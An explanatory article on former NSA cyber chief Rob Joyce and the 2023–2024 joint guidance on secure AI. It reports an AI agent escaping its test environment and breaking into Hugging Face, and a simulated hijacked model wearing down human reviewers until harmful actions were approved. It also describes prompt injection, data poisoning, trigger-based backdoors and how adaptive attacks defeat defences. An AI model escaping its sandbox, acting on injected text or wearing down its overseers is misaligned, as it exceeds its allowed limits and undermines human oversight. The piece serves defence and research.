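# Rob Joyce, the NSA and the 2023–2024 Joint Guidance on Secure AI

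## Rob Joyce's case for building security into AI from the start

Rob Joyce is a cybersecurity specialist who worked for 34 years at the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. He was its director of cybersecurity from 2021 until the end of March 2024. In that role, he argued that companies should build security into artificial intelligence while the technology is young, because the builders of the internet had left security for later.

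Two official documents give advice based on that idea. "Guidelines for Secure AI System Development" (the November 2023 guidelines) covers how to make AI systems. British and American cyber agencies led the work, with the NSA among 21 partner bodies. "Deploying AI Systems Securely" (the April 2024 guidance), led by the NSA with six partner agencies, is for organisations that run AI systems somebody else built.

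### The NSA's role and its AI Security Center

The NSA is best known for eavesdropping, but it also has a defensive job. The *2023 NSA Cybersecurity Year in Review* (NSA, 2023) lists national security systems first among the things the agency defends. These are US government systems that carry classified information or support military operations. Joyce explained the division of labour in April 2023 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank (transcript published as *A Conversation on Cybersecurity with NSA’s Rob Joyce*). The NSA works on the security of those systems, develops and certifies the nation's encryption, and passes what it learns from foreign intelligence to defence contractors. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has the much larger task of looking after federal civilian agencies and critical infrastructure. Joyce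 said the NSA cannot force a company to fix a flaw in its product, so when a company declines, the agency has to look for ways to raise the pressure.

In September 2023 General Paul Nakasone, then the NSA's director, announced the AI Security Center (AISC) to promote the secure development and use of AI in national security systems and the defence industry. According to the Associated Press' *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia* (2023), the center followed an NSA study that had identified the theft and sabotage of AI models as a major national security challenge. Nakasone put the unit inside the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, where NSA analysts swap threat information with private companies. By August 2026 the unit's web page used the name NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center*, but its mission still covered national security systems and the defence industry.

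Nakasone also defined AI security as protecting AI systems "from learning, doing and revealing the wrong thing" (Clark, 2023, *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency*). The three verbs roughly match the attacks that specialists call adversarial machine learning, which exploit weaknesses in machine-learning components, including their data, software and supply chains.

A system can learn the wrong thing through data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts training data or user feedback to change how a model behaves. A propagandist might fill hundreds of websites with a false claim so that a model trained on the web repeats it. The security technologist Bruce Schneier told a conference in April 2026 that Russian attempts to manipulate training data were already under way, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Attackers can also make a system do the wrong thing through prompt injection,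 which means placing text in a language model's input that makes it follow their instructions. Suppose a company's AI assistant summarises incoming email, and one message tells it to forward recent invoices to an outside address. The model receives that instruction as text, like the rest of the email, and may act on it as a command.

An AI system can reveal the wrong thing by leaking sensitive data. A related danger is theft of the model itself. Anyone who copies its weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, can run it without paying to train it.

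Joyce had worked on the attacking side, as head of Tailored Access Operations, the NSA's hacking arm, and was White House cybersecurity coordinator from March 2017 to May 2018, according to the NSA's *National Security Agency Announces Retirement of Cybersecurity Director* (2024). Joyce retired on 31 March 2024. When the AISC issued the April 2024 guidance, its first publication, on 15 April, Joyce's successor, Dave Luber, spoke for it, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA offers advice to strengthen AI system security*.

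### The comparison with the early internet

Joyce made his best-known statement on the subject in the NSA's press release announcing the guidelines on 27 November 2023 (NSA, 2023). He said the agencies wished they could "rewind time and bake security into the start of the internet". He added that they had that chance with AI and needed to seize it.

Few specialists would dispute the first premise, that security came late to the internet. The designers of the early network mostly assumed that its users could trust one another, and the basic email protocol did not check that a message came from its stated sender. Joyce spent the following years illustrating the second premise, that fixing security late costs more than building it in early, mostly with examples unrelated to AI.

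The third, that AI in late 2023 was still early enough to do better, is the weakest of the set. Joyce kept to it after retiring, saying in The Cipher Brief's *Former NSA Director of Cybersecurity on Transformative Power of AI* (2024) that the technology was "still in its infancy". That is fair for the models, but an AI product also includes web servers, software packages, login systems and cloud accounts, which carry the internet's old weaknesses. A break-in in July 2026 showed how much flaws in this surrounding software matter. Nextgov/FCW's *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* (2026) describes how an OpenAI agent, under test for its skill at finding flaws, escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agent escaped through a flaw in an internal package-management service and entered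 Hugging Face through two flaws in systems that process datasets.

Joyce's fourth premise, which he left unstated, is that engineers know what a secure AI system looks like. For the internet, the remedies are at least familiar, such as encrypting traffic, checking identities and limiting what each account may do. Prompt injection has no comparable remedy, since a language model takes in its owner's instructions and a stranger's text through the same channel. Duncan Greatwood, who heads the security company Xage, told Nextgov/FCW that telling an agent to avoid certain actions is not enough because those instructions can fail. He recommends separate controls that make it technically impossible for the agent to access anything it isn't authorized to use. If Greatwood is right, much of the security that can be built in from the start lies outside the model. Joyce's argument then supports a more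 modest conclusion, that engineers should decide early what the system can access because nobody can yet guarantee how it will behave.

### What Joyce said of cloud services and what Joyce said of AI

The NSA's press release ties Joyce's argument to two established slogans. Secure by design means that a product's maker takes responsibility for its customers' security and builds in protection from the design stage. Secure by default means that the product ships with its safest settings on. The release applies both principles to AI "providers", which in the November 2023 guidelines means anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under their own name.

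Seven months earlier, at CSIS, Joyce had used both phrases about cloud computing. He said that for years new cloud accounts had been set up for ease of use, and customers had to know enough to lock them down themselves. Companies were improving the defaults, though "we're not all the way there". His remark describes how a young product becomes insecure when a vendor competing for customers makes it easy to start using and leaves the safety settings to buyers who may not know they exist. AI vendors face the same temptation, but this is an inference, as Joyce made no claim about AI in that remark.

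Joyce also made this point about human error when discussing fraudulent email. Joyce admitted that anyone who did a little research could eventually write a message that would get even the NSA's cybersecurity director to click on a bad link. Training staff never to click is therefore a poor plan. It is better to "assume the humans are human" and design the network so that one mistake does little damage. The same reasoning applies fairly well to AI, since an assistant that reads a thousand emails a day will eventually read one that fools it.

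Joyce also said that day that language models hallucinate, "meaning they will generate data that's not real", and that the NSA cannot give invented facts to the president or to soldiers. He still saw a near-term use for them. If a model sorts through a large amount of material and is right about 90 percent of what it brings up, a human analyst who checks the results still benefits. Asked about theft from companies such as OpenAI, Joyce declined to discuss specific threats, but said that China and others had gone after every important American industrial advance, from chemicals to batteries, and that he saw no reason why AI models would be different. Later that month, at the RSA Conference, a large security industry gathering in San Francisco, he said that people would also try to manipulate models, and that it was still unclear how to get "trust and assurance" in tools that everyone was about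 to rely on, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

### A forecast that changed

Joyce's view of what AI could do for hackers changed a lot in three years. *AI tools like ChatGPT likely to empower hacks, NSA cyber boss warns* (Demarest, 2023) dates the CSIS event to 11 April 2023. There, Joyce raised the possibility of asking a model to find all the zero-days in a piece of software, meaning flaws unknown to those who could fix them. He said AI would not be able to do this, at least for the next year, but would speed up hackers' work and write convincing English for their phishing emails. In another speech that week, according to The CyberWire, he said AI would "increase the pace of the threat" but not create the threat itself.

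By January 2024 Joyce was saying that less capable hackers had begun to use AI to guide their operations. Fordham Now's *Hackers use AI to improve English, says NSA official* quotes him as still calling AI "absolutely an advantage for the defense" in the near term. His reason was that machine learning could detect Chinese intruders in American pipelines and transport systems. They used accounts that looked legitimate and no malware that antivirus software could catch, but the accounts did not behave like those of ordinary staff. In the Cipher Brief interview later that year, Joyce said AI "is not capable of finding zero-day vulnerabilities" and was "just not there yet".

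That assessment was out of date within about a year. In June 2025 an AI agent called XBOW reached the top of the leaderboard at HackerOne, a platform through which researchers report flaws to companies. Joyce had already changed course by then. In *Mythos, Glasswing and the Vuln-pocalypse*, Joyce (2026) traces the new warning to the RSA Conference of April 2025. The warning was that AI agents were getting better at finding flaws at an astounding rate and would upset the balance between attack and defence. This is Joyce's own recollection, written a year later in the week when events had borne the warning out, and it does not mention the 2024 interview.

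In March 2026 Joyce told the same conference that AI-run attacks had arrived. His example was a campaign reported by Breaking Defense (2025), in which a Chinese state-sponsored group posed as legitimate security testers and tricked Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, into hacking roughly 30 government and industry targets. According to Joyce Cyber's *RSA Vulnerability Talk Coverage* (2026), Joyce said the attackers had split the operation into small steps and had AI agents carry them out, from the first scan to the theft of data, and that the approach worked. He saw the machines' advantage as patience more than brilliance, since they do not tire of reading code.

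It is debatable how much the campaign proves. *Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy* describes independent researchers who doubted that the automation was as unprecedented as Anthropic said. Their objection is more about how new the method was than about Joyce's narrower point that it got results. Later evidence supports Joyce's view. The US Government Accountability Office's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) lists attacks in which AI agents handle several stages with minimal human input as an emerging trend. It also describes a February 2026 case in which a low-skilled attacker used commercial AI services to break into devices that had weak passwords and no second login check. This case matches what Joyce had said two years earlier about less capable hackers.

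Anthropic then judged its model Claude Mythos too good at finding and exploiting flaws to release publicly, and gave access to about 50 organisations, including Microsoft and Apple, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Schneier notes in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that the model's finds included a 27-year-old bug in the operating system OpenBSD. Joyce said on 8 April 2026 that Mythos outdid almost every human practitioner, and that adversaries would have the same abilities in six to eighteen months, "certainly not longer".

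Jamison (2026), in *Former NSA Cyber Leaders Warn AI Is Accelerating Offensive Cyber Operations*, reports that Joyce called that summer's Hugging Face break-in a "watershed moment" and compared it to the Morris worm, a program that disrupted thousands of computers in 1988. Joyce had also compared AI to the internet in 2023, when he saw time to avoid repeating the internet's mistakes. The Morris worm comparison implies that AI has already had its first notorious accident.

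The agent in that case belonged to OpenAI, which Joyce advises. The biography on Joyce's consulting site, Joyce Cyber, also lists Microsoft, the accounting and consulting firm PwC, and the security companies Nightwing, Corelight and Sandfly Security as clients. Joyce is a venture partner at DataTribe, which builds cybersecurity start-ups, and sits on the board of the security firm BlueVoyant. So Joyce has ties both to companies that make powerful AI and to companies that gain when customers fear it. At the 2026 conference, Joyce urged defenders to get very good at the basics, which brings security companies little business, but also to buy or build AI that detects odd behaviour and to have AI agents attack their own networks, which are both growing lines of business. These ties are a reason to check Joyce's forecasts against figures from elsewhere, though they don't make the forecasts wrong.

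### Finding flaws and fixing them

Joyce's most easily checked forecast, made at a Google event in Washington in September 2025, was that software left unpatched would become the biggest source of risk. Optimists expected AI to scan all the world's software and fix the bugs before criminals could use them. "Well, the problem with that theory is, we suck at patching," Joyce said, as Cybersecurity Dive reported. A flaw goes away only when someone writes a fix and someone else installs it. Google and its peers could keep up, but a great deal of technology is too old, has lost its vendor's support or has nobody on hand to install fixes. For that software, each flaw AI finds helps attackers more than owners. Joyce spoke of a "firestorm" that might have to burn things down before anyone rebuilt them better.

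Joyce's complaint predated the AI boom. At CSIS in 2023, he described taking serious flaws to companies and being told that the product had reached the end of its life, or that the flaw was a feature. Publishing the details at that point would only have helped attackers.

Figures from late 2026 largely support Joyce's argument. Infosecurity Magazine (November 2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck of Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found with AI. VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so about 4 percent of the total had a recorded fix. Some of those reports must have been recent, and fixes can take time to appear in a ledger, so the true share may be higher, but it would have to be many times higher to support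 the optimists' theory. The count also leaves out whether customers installed the fixes, which is the second half of Joyce's problem.

The large vendors look different, as Joyce predicted. Krebs on Security reported in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (October 2026) that Microsoft had fixed more flaws that month than in any earlier full year, and that language models were responsible for much of the volume.

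The small share of flaws that attackers exploit is evidence against the firestorm. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, November 2026) put the year's total above 100,000 by mid-November and cited VulnCheck's estimate that attackers were still exploiting only about 1.4 percent of recorded flaws. But a steady share of a doubled total means roughly twice as many flaws under attack, and defenders seldom know in advance which ones.

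Other specialists disagree about this, though less sharply than the headlines suggest. Otto (2026), in *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'*, interviewed three who, like Joyce, think AI finds bugs faster than anyone can fix them. Johnson (2026), in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, collected experts who believe that familiar security controls can largely contain the danger. Sean Cairncross, the US national cyber director, took a middle position in September 2026, saying that AI had exposed long-standing problems and had not created new ones, according to Starks (2026), in *Governments ‘buying time’ in race between innovation, security, national cyber director says*. Joyce could agree with nearly all of that, since the old flaws are what worry him. The two disagree over whether organisations that neglected the basics for twenty years will now attend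 to them in time.

Secure design cannot help a factory controller that shipped in 2005. For such equipment, Joyce advised in April 2026 taking an inventory, retiring what nobody can defend and modernising the rest, which is the expensive late repair described in the second premise. AI strengthens the case for secure design in new products, because a maker who runs an automated bug-finder before release fixes each flaw once, whereas after release every customer has to install the fix, and many never will. Schneier (2019), in *Machine Learning to Detect Software Vulnerabilities*, predicted that such tools would first expose hundreds of flaws in devices that have no engineers to write patches and no way to install them, and much later might make software flaws a thing of the past.

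AI products will age as well. Joyce (2025) told companies to "plan for security in your sprint to deploy" in *Managing the Cyber Risks for AI Agents*, a note introducing a PwC paper he contributed to. An agent that a company connects to its email and files this year may still be in use after the vendor has lost interest in it. By then it will be too late to decide whether the agent can take updates, or how much it can reach if someone hijacks it.

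## The November 2023 guidelines for developing AI systems

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and CISA led the work on the November 2023 *Guidelines for secure AI system development*. The document lists 21 partners from 17 countries, including the NSA, the FBI and the cyber agencies of France, Germany, Israel and Singapore. Another 17 organisations contributed. Eleven are companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the rest are research bodies such as RAND and the Alan Turing Institute. In *Introducing the guidelines for secure AI*, the NCSC's Claire W linked the document to the AI Safety Summit that Britain had hosted at the start of that month, and promised that the two lead agencies would review it regularly.

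The NSA comes first on the partner list. According to the NSA's press release, the NCSC and CISA "co-authored" the text with the NSA and other partners. Neither source shows which agency wrote which passages, so readers cannot tell which advice came from Joyce's staff.

### Who is responsible for security

The guidelines apply to all kinds of machine learning, but not to programs that follow rules written by hand. The agencies first describe a simple arrangement in which a provider builds and maintains the system, and a user supplies inputs and receives outputs. They then explain that fewer and fewer products work this way, because providers now often build on someone else's model, data or remote service, and end users can't see or judge those components.

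NCSC and CISA ask providers of AI components to take responsibility for the security of users further down the supply chain. Providers should build in protections where they can and make each setting's safest option the default. If risks remain, providers should tell customers which ones they and their own users are accepting, and advise them on how to use the component securely. The agencies admit that this takes significant resources but argue, as Joyce did, that it prevents costly redesigns later.

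The agencies wrote the guidelines mainly for firms that build AI systems on a model that somebody else may have made. For example, a shoe retailer might want an assistant that answers customers' messages, looks up their orders and issues refunds. If the retailer rents a language model from an AI company and its own programmers build the rest, it is both a user of the model and the provider of the assistant.

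The retailer's case also shows a weakness in the scheme. The AI company cannot guarantee that its model will ignore instructions hidden in a stranger's text, so it can only warn its customers about the remaining risk. That risk then passes to the retailer, which knows far less about language models. A warning is better than silence, but the agencies don't explain what a provider owes to customers who lack the skill to act on it.

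### Design

The first of the four stages has four headings, which cover staff awareness, threat modelling, designing for security as well as function, and choosing a model. Staff awareness mostly means training. In threat modelling, a team lists what an attacker might want from the system, works out how the attacker could get it, estimates the damage and records what it decided to do. The retailer's list might include a customer who falsely claims that a parcel never arrived, a customer whose message contains instructions for the assistant, and someone who wants a stranger's address. The agencies also want the team to consider how an AI component might behave unexpectedly without an attacker, for example if the assistant misreads a complaint and refunds the wrong order.

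The guidelines then ask developers to consider whether AI is the right tool for the task. In handling refunds, a language model is well suited to making sense of an angry, misspelt message. A database and a few lines of ordinary code should check whether the customer bought the shoes within the last 30 days and whether the shop has already refunded them.

The agencies advise providers to restrict the actions an AI component can trigger, with fail-safes outside the AI if necessary. This is one bullet point in a long list, but it is the most important advice in the document for the refund assistant. The list also includes least privilege, the old security rule that each part of a system gets only the access its job requires. Under this rule, the assistant can read only the logged-in customer's orders, and it can request a refund but not change a price. The agencies also want users to opt in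 to riskier features after reading an explanation of them.

Anyone who imports a model from outside should treat it as untrusted code. A model is mostly a long list of numbers, but some file formats can also carry program instructions, which a computer may run when it opens the file. The importer should therefore scan the file and open it first in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where hostile code can do little harm. The retailer rents its main model and never handles the file, but the warning applies if its programmers also download a small free model to sort messages by topic.

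The trade-offs in choosing a model depend on the threats the team has listed. The agencies note that a simpler model may be easier to interpret and debug than a large one. They also want controls on what data goes to an outside service. The retailer, for example, would have to decide whether the AI company needs a customer's full address to answer a question about laces.

### Development

The next four headings cover the supply chain, assets, documentation and technical debt. A provider should hold AI suppliers to the standards it applies to other software suppliers, and have an alternative ready for critical systems in case a supplier fails to meet them. The retailer could arrange to switch to another model or to send customers to human staff.

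The agencies' list of assets includes prompts, user feedback and logs, which many firms would leave out. The assistant's logs contain names, orders and complaints, so a thief may want them as much as the customer database. The agencies also advise providers to track versions so that they can return to a known good state. If someone tampers with the assistant's standing instructions, the retailer can restore last week's copy.

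The agencies want providers to document where training data came from, what the model is for and how it might fail, and to plan for the system's retirement. They expect AI teams to build up a lot of technical debt, the extra work that engineers' shortcuts create later, because development is fast and the field has few settled protocols. Most of this advice is ordinary software discipline, which makes it easy to skip over, but the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face went through ordinary software.

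### Deployment

The guidelines cover the release of a system under five headings. Securing the infrastructure means controlling who can reach the models, data and interfaces, and keeping sensitive code and data in separate environments. Protecting the model includes checking whether anyone has altered its file. This check uses a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from the file, which changes if even one number in the model changes. The agencies want developers to compute and share the hash as soon as training ends. A customer who downloads the model can then compute the hash again and compare the two.

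A matching hash shows that the customer has the same file the developer hashed. It doesn't show that the training data was clean, because a model poisoned during training also has a valid hash. An attacker can also defeat the check by replacing both the file and the published hash. Digital signatures help prevent this because forging one requires the developer's secret key, which is why the agencies stress careful handling of keys. The retailer can't use either method on its rented model because it has no file to check, so it has to trust the supplier.

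Incident plans should assume that something will go wrong. Providers should keep offline backups, train the people who will respond, and give customers good audit logs at no extra charge. A sensible plan for the retailer would name someone who can switch off the assistant's refund function on a Sunday night and leave the rest running.

Before release, the provider should test the system's security through benchmarks and red teaming, in which testers act as attackers. The retailer would ask testers to try to get refunds they aren't owed. The agencies place tests of safety and fairness outside the document's scope, which is reasonable for cyber agencies, but "secure AI" therefore covers less than the term suggests. A retailer could follow all the advice and still release an assistant that turns down more refunds from customers who write poor English.

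The fifth heading concerns the product's users. Ideally, the product offers only the safest setting. Where customers need a choice, the default should protect them against common threats. If the retailer sells its assistant to other shops, the refund feature should be off by default.

### Operation and maintenance

The last four headings cover monitoring the system's behaviour, monitoring its inputs, updating it and sharing what the provider learns. Providers should look for gradual changes as well as sudden ones. A refund total that creeps up over three months is harder to spot than one that doubles overnight. Logging customers' messages, within the limits of privacy law, lets investigators reconstruct what happened. Sharing lessons includes giving outside researchers permission to look for flaws and report them.

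The agencies recommend automatic updates by default, but they also warn that a change to data, models or prompts can change how a system behaves, and that providers should treat major updates like new versions. The retailer wants fixes for its web server installed immediately, but it does not want the AI company to replace the model overnight, because the new one may interpret the refund policy differently. The agencies suggest that suppliers offer previews and versioned interfaces, which would let the retailer stay on the old model while it repeats its red-team tests on the new one.

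### Prompt injection

The agencies name prompt injection only once, as an example of an attack, but several of their recommendations are relevant to it. They advise providers to check and clean inputs, try to detect hostile ones, put guardrails around outputs and restrict what the AI can do. They don't rank these measures, so a retailer with a small budget could buy an input filter and believe it had dealt with the problem.

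Two years later David C, an NCSC specialist, did rank them in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post of 8 December 2025. The post compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an old attack on websites in which an attacker types database commands into a form meant for something harmless, such as a name. Engineers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the customer's text to the database separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command. A language model has no such separation, since it only predicts the next fragment of text from everything before it.

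David C concluded that prompt injection may never be fully solved. He therefore advised designers to put more effort into fixed safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do, and less into keeping bad text away from the model. He was especially wary of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can always find another wording. He added that a language model may be the wrong tool for a business that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. The same month, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) called the problem "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", although the company reported progress in training its browser agent to resist such attacks.

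David C recalled that SQL injection peaked around 2010, after firms had built databases into websites without protecting them. He feared a similar wave of breaches as firms add AI to everything. Joyce made a similar but broader comparison with the early internet.

Research has mostly supported his ranking. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), researchers fully or substantially broke 12 well-known defences by adapting their attacks to each one. Most earlier tests had used a fixed list of attacks, which makes filters look more effective than they are. In *AutoDojo* (2026), Ma, Li and colleagues tested ten defences. One filter, guarding a small, older OpenAI model, stopped every attack on the fixed list, but 28 percent succeeded when the attacks adapted. They also found that attacks worked much more often when the user had left the choice of action open, which is a reason to give an assistant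 narrow tasks.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more than 20,000 attacks on nine set-ups in which a model held secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Ordinary code that checked each reply before the user saw it prevented any leaks in 15,000 attacks. Secrets are a fairly easy case because a program can search for a known password. Undeserved refunds are harder to catch this way because nobody can specify every case in advance.

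The evidence for limiting AI agents' actions is good, but there is less of it. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, tested Progent, a program that checks each action an agent proposes against a set of permissions. Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 25.8 percent to 4.2 percent, and an attack tailored to get around it was no more successful. But the share of tasks the agent completed under attack also fell sharply, from 45.2 percent to 27.1 percent. The researchers used one small model and one tailored attack, and they work for a company that builds security tools on the same principle.

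Limits on a model's use of tools stop more attacks when they are tied to the specific task. Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, placed a checking program between two small open models and the tools they could use. Under the strictest rules, the larger model still tried to do what the attacker wanted in 84 percent of attacks, but the program let only 7.7 percent through. For the smaller model, the figures were 64 and 1.3 percent. The study also collected 33 attack variants that would work against an unprotected system. A plain list of permitted tools would have let 27 of them through, while rules tied to the task would have let through only one. The retailer therefore needs a rule that lets the assistant refund this order, to this customer, up to the price paid, rather than one that lets it issue refunds in general.

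Some of the results favour the filters. In the same experiment, Aljumaily and colleagues found that marking untrusted text and adding a detector stopped every attack on the larger model, while the strictest rules stopped fewer. But they used a fixed set of attacks, and filters appear most effective under that condition.

The results in *INFUSE* (2026) are harder to dismiss. *INFUSE* adapted Progent and another system, CaMeL, to agents that type commands directly into a computer. CaMeL takes its plan from the user's request alone, so text the agent reads later cannot change it. The CaMeL-style version barely changed how often attacks succeeded, and Progent made the agents 64 to 75 percent less useful on three of the four models tested for usefulness. The paper cautions that these results apply only to its own adaptations, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) cites tests on a standard benchmark in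 which CaMeL was much more secure than several input-level defences, with a modest loss of usefulness. The kind of work probably explains part of the disagreement. A refund desk does only a few things, but an agent that types commands can do almost anything, so rules tight enough to be safe also block much of its job.

Models are also getting better at resisting prompt injection. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 model had the best result yet on a benchmark run by the security firm Gray Swan. But a low failure rate is less comforting when attackers can keep trying, as they can with a shop's chat window that is open to everyone all night. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, on coding tasks. Attackers succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63 percent with a hundred. In August 2026 the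 NCSC issued interim advice on AI agents that told firms not to rely on safety features inside the model, according to Heaton (2026) in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*. Mascellino (2026) reports in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* that the agency recommended sandboxing, human oversight and tight access controls.

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue for a strict version of that approach in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. They say that once an agent has read untrusted text, it should be impossible for that text to trigger any harmful action. The refund assistant can't follow this rule strictly, because the customer's refund request is itself untrusted text. In their own example, a furniture shop's chatbot that can file returns, they suggest making customers prove who they are before the chatbot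 acts, or blocking its access to everyone else's data.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) uses refunds to make a similar point. A customer-service agent, human or AI, will sometimes fall for a lie, so the company's other systems should cap what the agent can give away. The shoe retailer can do this with code that the model can't change. The code checks that the order belongs to the logged-in customer, that the shop hasn't already refunded it, and that the money goes back to the card that paid. It might also limit automatic refunds to 200 a day and £50 each. However thoroughly someone fools the assistant, the shop can then lose at most £10,000 a day, provided the code works. An input filter may make that loss less likely, but it can't limit its size.

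Larger refunds would go to a member of staff, who can be worn down by repeated requests. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a hijacked model whose actions needed human approval but were not checked by a program. By repeating its requests, the model always got a seriously harmful action approved eventually. Automatically refusing every request after the first in each session cut that rate to 17 percent. The percentages are rough because the researchers had to assume how quickly reviewers tire, but a limit on requests would be little burden to the retailer.

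Narisetty and colleagues point out that limits on actions also do not prevent false statements. If an instruction hidden in a product review leads the assistant to tell customers that the deadline for returns has passed, the refund code has nothing to block because no money moves.

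## The April 2024 guidance for deploying AI systems

Joyce had left the NSA two weeks before the AISC published the April 2024 guidance on 15 April. His successor, Dave Luber, had been the agency's deputy director of cybersecurity, according to NSA's *National Security Agency Announces Dave Luber as Director of Cybersecurity* (2024). In the NSA's press release (2024), Luber said that AI brings great opportunity but also "opportunities for malicious activity". Seven agencies from five countries wrote the guidance. Joint work of this kind usually takes more than two weeks, so much of the drafting probably happened under Joyce. Neither the guidance nor the press release mentions him.

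NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) expands the November 2023 guidelines' sections on deployment and on operation and maintenance, and refers readers to those guidelines for design and development. The main change is that the advice is now for customers installing and running a system, rather than mostly for providers releasing one. In November, for instance, the agencies wanted developers to share a hash of each model file. In April they wanted the customer to check where the file came from and whether anyone had altered it, then keep a hash and an encrypted copy where nobody could tamper with them.

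### Who the guidance is for

The guidance covers systems based on machine learning. It best suits organisations that run externally developed AI on their own premises or in a private cloud (cloud computing reserved for one organisation), especially where the threat is high and the system valuable. It does not apply to organisations that only use AI deployed by others. In its press release, the NSA says it intended the guidance for defence companies and owners of national security systems, though anyone bringing AI into a managed environment can use it.

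This scope mostly excludes the shoe retailer and offices whose staff use a chatbot through a web browser, because an AI company runs the model in both cases. For a better example, suppose a defence contractor with 200 employees repairs landing gear for military aircraft. It wants a language model to search and summarise its repair reports, which it is not allowed to send to an outside service. Its engineers download a free model, fine-tune it (train it a little further) on the reports and install it on the firm's own servers.

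### Securing the environment

The agencies begin with the computers, networks and people around the model. They want one person to be responsible for the security of both the AI system and the whole organisation. Otherwise the contractor's engineers might install the model on a spare server that the IT department doesn't know about and never patches. Most of this advice is ordinary good practice, and the agencies link much of it to the Cybersecurity Performance Goals, a list of minimum protections that CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, recommend to every organisation.

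The guidance also makes the less ordinary demand that customers require a threat model from the system's main developer. The customer's own team then uses it to decide where to add protection. A paying customer can write this requirement into its contract, but the landing-gear firm downloaded its model for free, so it has no contract and no leverage. Even a good threat model would be incomplete, because the developer can't know that the firm's reports reveal which aircraft are out of service, so the firm has to work out for itself who would want those reports.

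The agencies also advise running the model in a sandbox, behind a firewall that allows only listed connections. If the downloaded file hides a program that tries to send repair reports to a stranger's server, the firewall blocks it. This may be the contractor's most valuable protection, since it works even if nobody recognises the attack. The firewall doesn't stop wrong answers, because the model's answers reach the mechanic over a permitted connection.

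The agencies recommend giving only a few privileged users access to the weights, under two-person control, so that nobody can act alone. The US military applies the same rule to nuclear weapons. At the contractor, the rule would stop one disgruntled engineer, or a hacker with one engineer's login, from copying or replacing the model file. Two people could still conspire, or approve each other's requests without reading them. The second is quite likely in a firm where perhaps three people are qualified to work on the model. A hacker who controls the server may not need anyone's approval, because the server has to load the weights to run the model.

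The agencies want customers to assume that a breach has happened or will happen. Customers should therefore be able to block a suspicious user at once, or cut all incoming connections to the model in a serious incident. The contractor can do this calmly only if its mechanics still know how to find a report without the model.

### Checking the model before and after installation

As in November, the agencies want staff to scan an imported model in a sealed-off zone before it reaches the main network. They also mention safetensors, a file format that stores a model's numbers without any code. These precautions would catch or rule out most malicious files. Digital signatures and checksums would show whether someone had swapped the file on its way to the contractor or altered it on the server afterward.

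These checks, like the hashes in the November guidelines, would not reveal that somebody had trained a model to misbehave. NIST's standard classification of attacks on machine learning (2025) describes backdoors, which leave a model behaving normally until a particular word or pattern appears. For example, the contractor's model might summarise every report correctly except those that mention one part number, where it would leave out any reference to cracks. It would pass its tests unless a tester happened to try that part number.

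Fine-tuning by the contractor might not remove the backdoor. NIST cites research in which backdoors survived fine-tuning and additional safety training. It says ordinary scanning helps with some supply-chain risks, but finding poisoned models requires new methods, and it calls making models robust to such poisoning "a critical open problem". NIST also says poisoning is hard to carry out in the real world, because the attacker needs control over the training. That is less reassuring for a firm choosing among free models online, since an attacker can train one and offer it for download.

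As a fallback, NIST advises treating the model as an untrusted component and limiting the harm its output can do. The NCSC later gave similar advice for prompt injection. For the contractor, this means a mechanic reads the original report before signing off a repair, regardless of what is in the summary.

The agencies also tell customers to prepare automated rollbacks to the last known good version. To use one, the contractor needs to know which version was good, and if the backdoor arrived with the first download, every saved copy has it. A rollback also can't retrieve stolen reports.

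### Running the system

Once the system is running, the agencies want strict rules on who can use or change it. They prefer rules based on several attributes to rules based on job roles alone. Under a role-based rule, every engineer at the contractor could query the model. An attribute-based rule could also require the engineer to work on the right aircraft programme and use a company computer. The agencies also want administrators to pass a second login check and use a dedicated, locked-down workstation.

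Fine-tuning can undermine these rules. If the contractor trains one model on reports from two aircraft programmes, the weights may retain details of both, and the model can't reliably limit each engineer to the details they are allowed to see. The firm would do better to keep the reports in a database and have ordinary software fetch only those the engineer is allowed to read. The model could then summarise them without being trained on them. The agencies don't discuss this choice, though it probably matters more to a firm with secrets than most of the settings they do discuss.

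The agencies also recommend hiring outside experts to audit and attack the system before it goes live. Outsiders might notice weaknesses that staff take for granted, such as a model that accepts questions from any computer in the building. NIST warns that such tests can miss weaknesses that attackers with more time, money or luck would find, and that the results go out of date. In the April guidance, the agencies partly address the second problem by telling customers to repeat a full evaluation of accuracy, performance and security before switching to a new version of the model.

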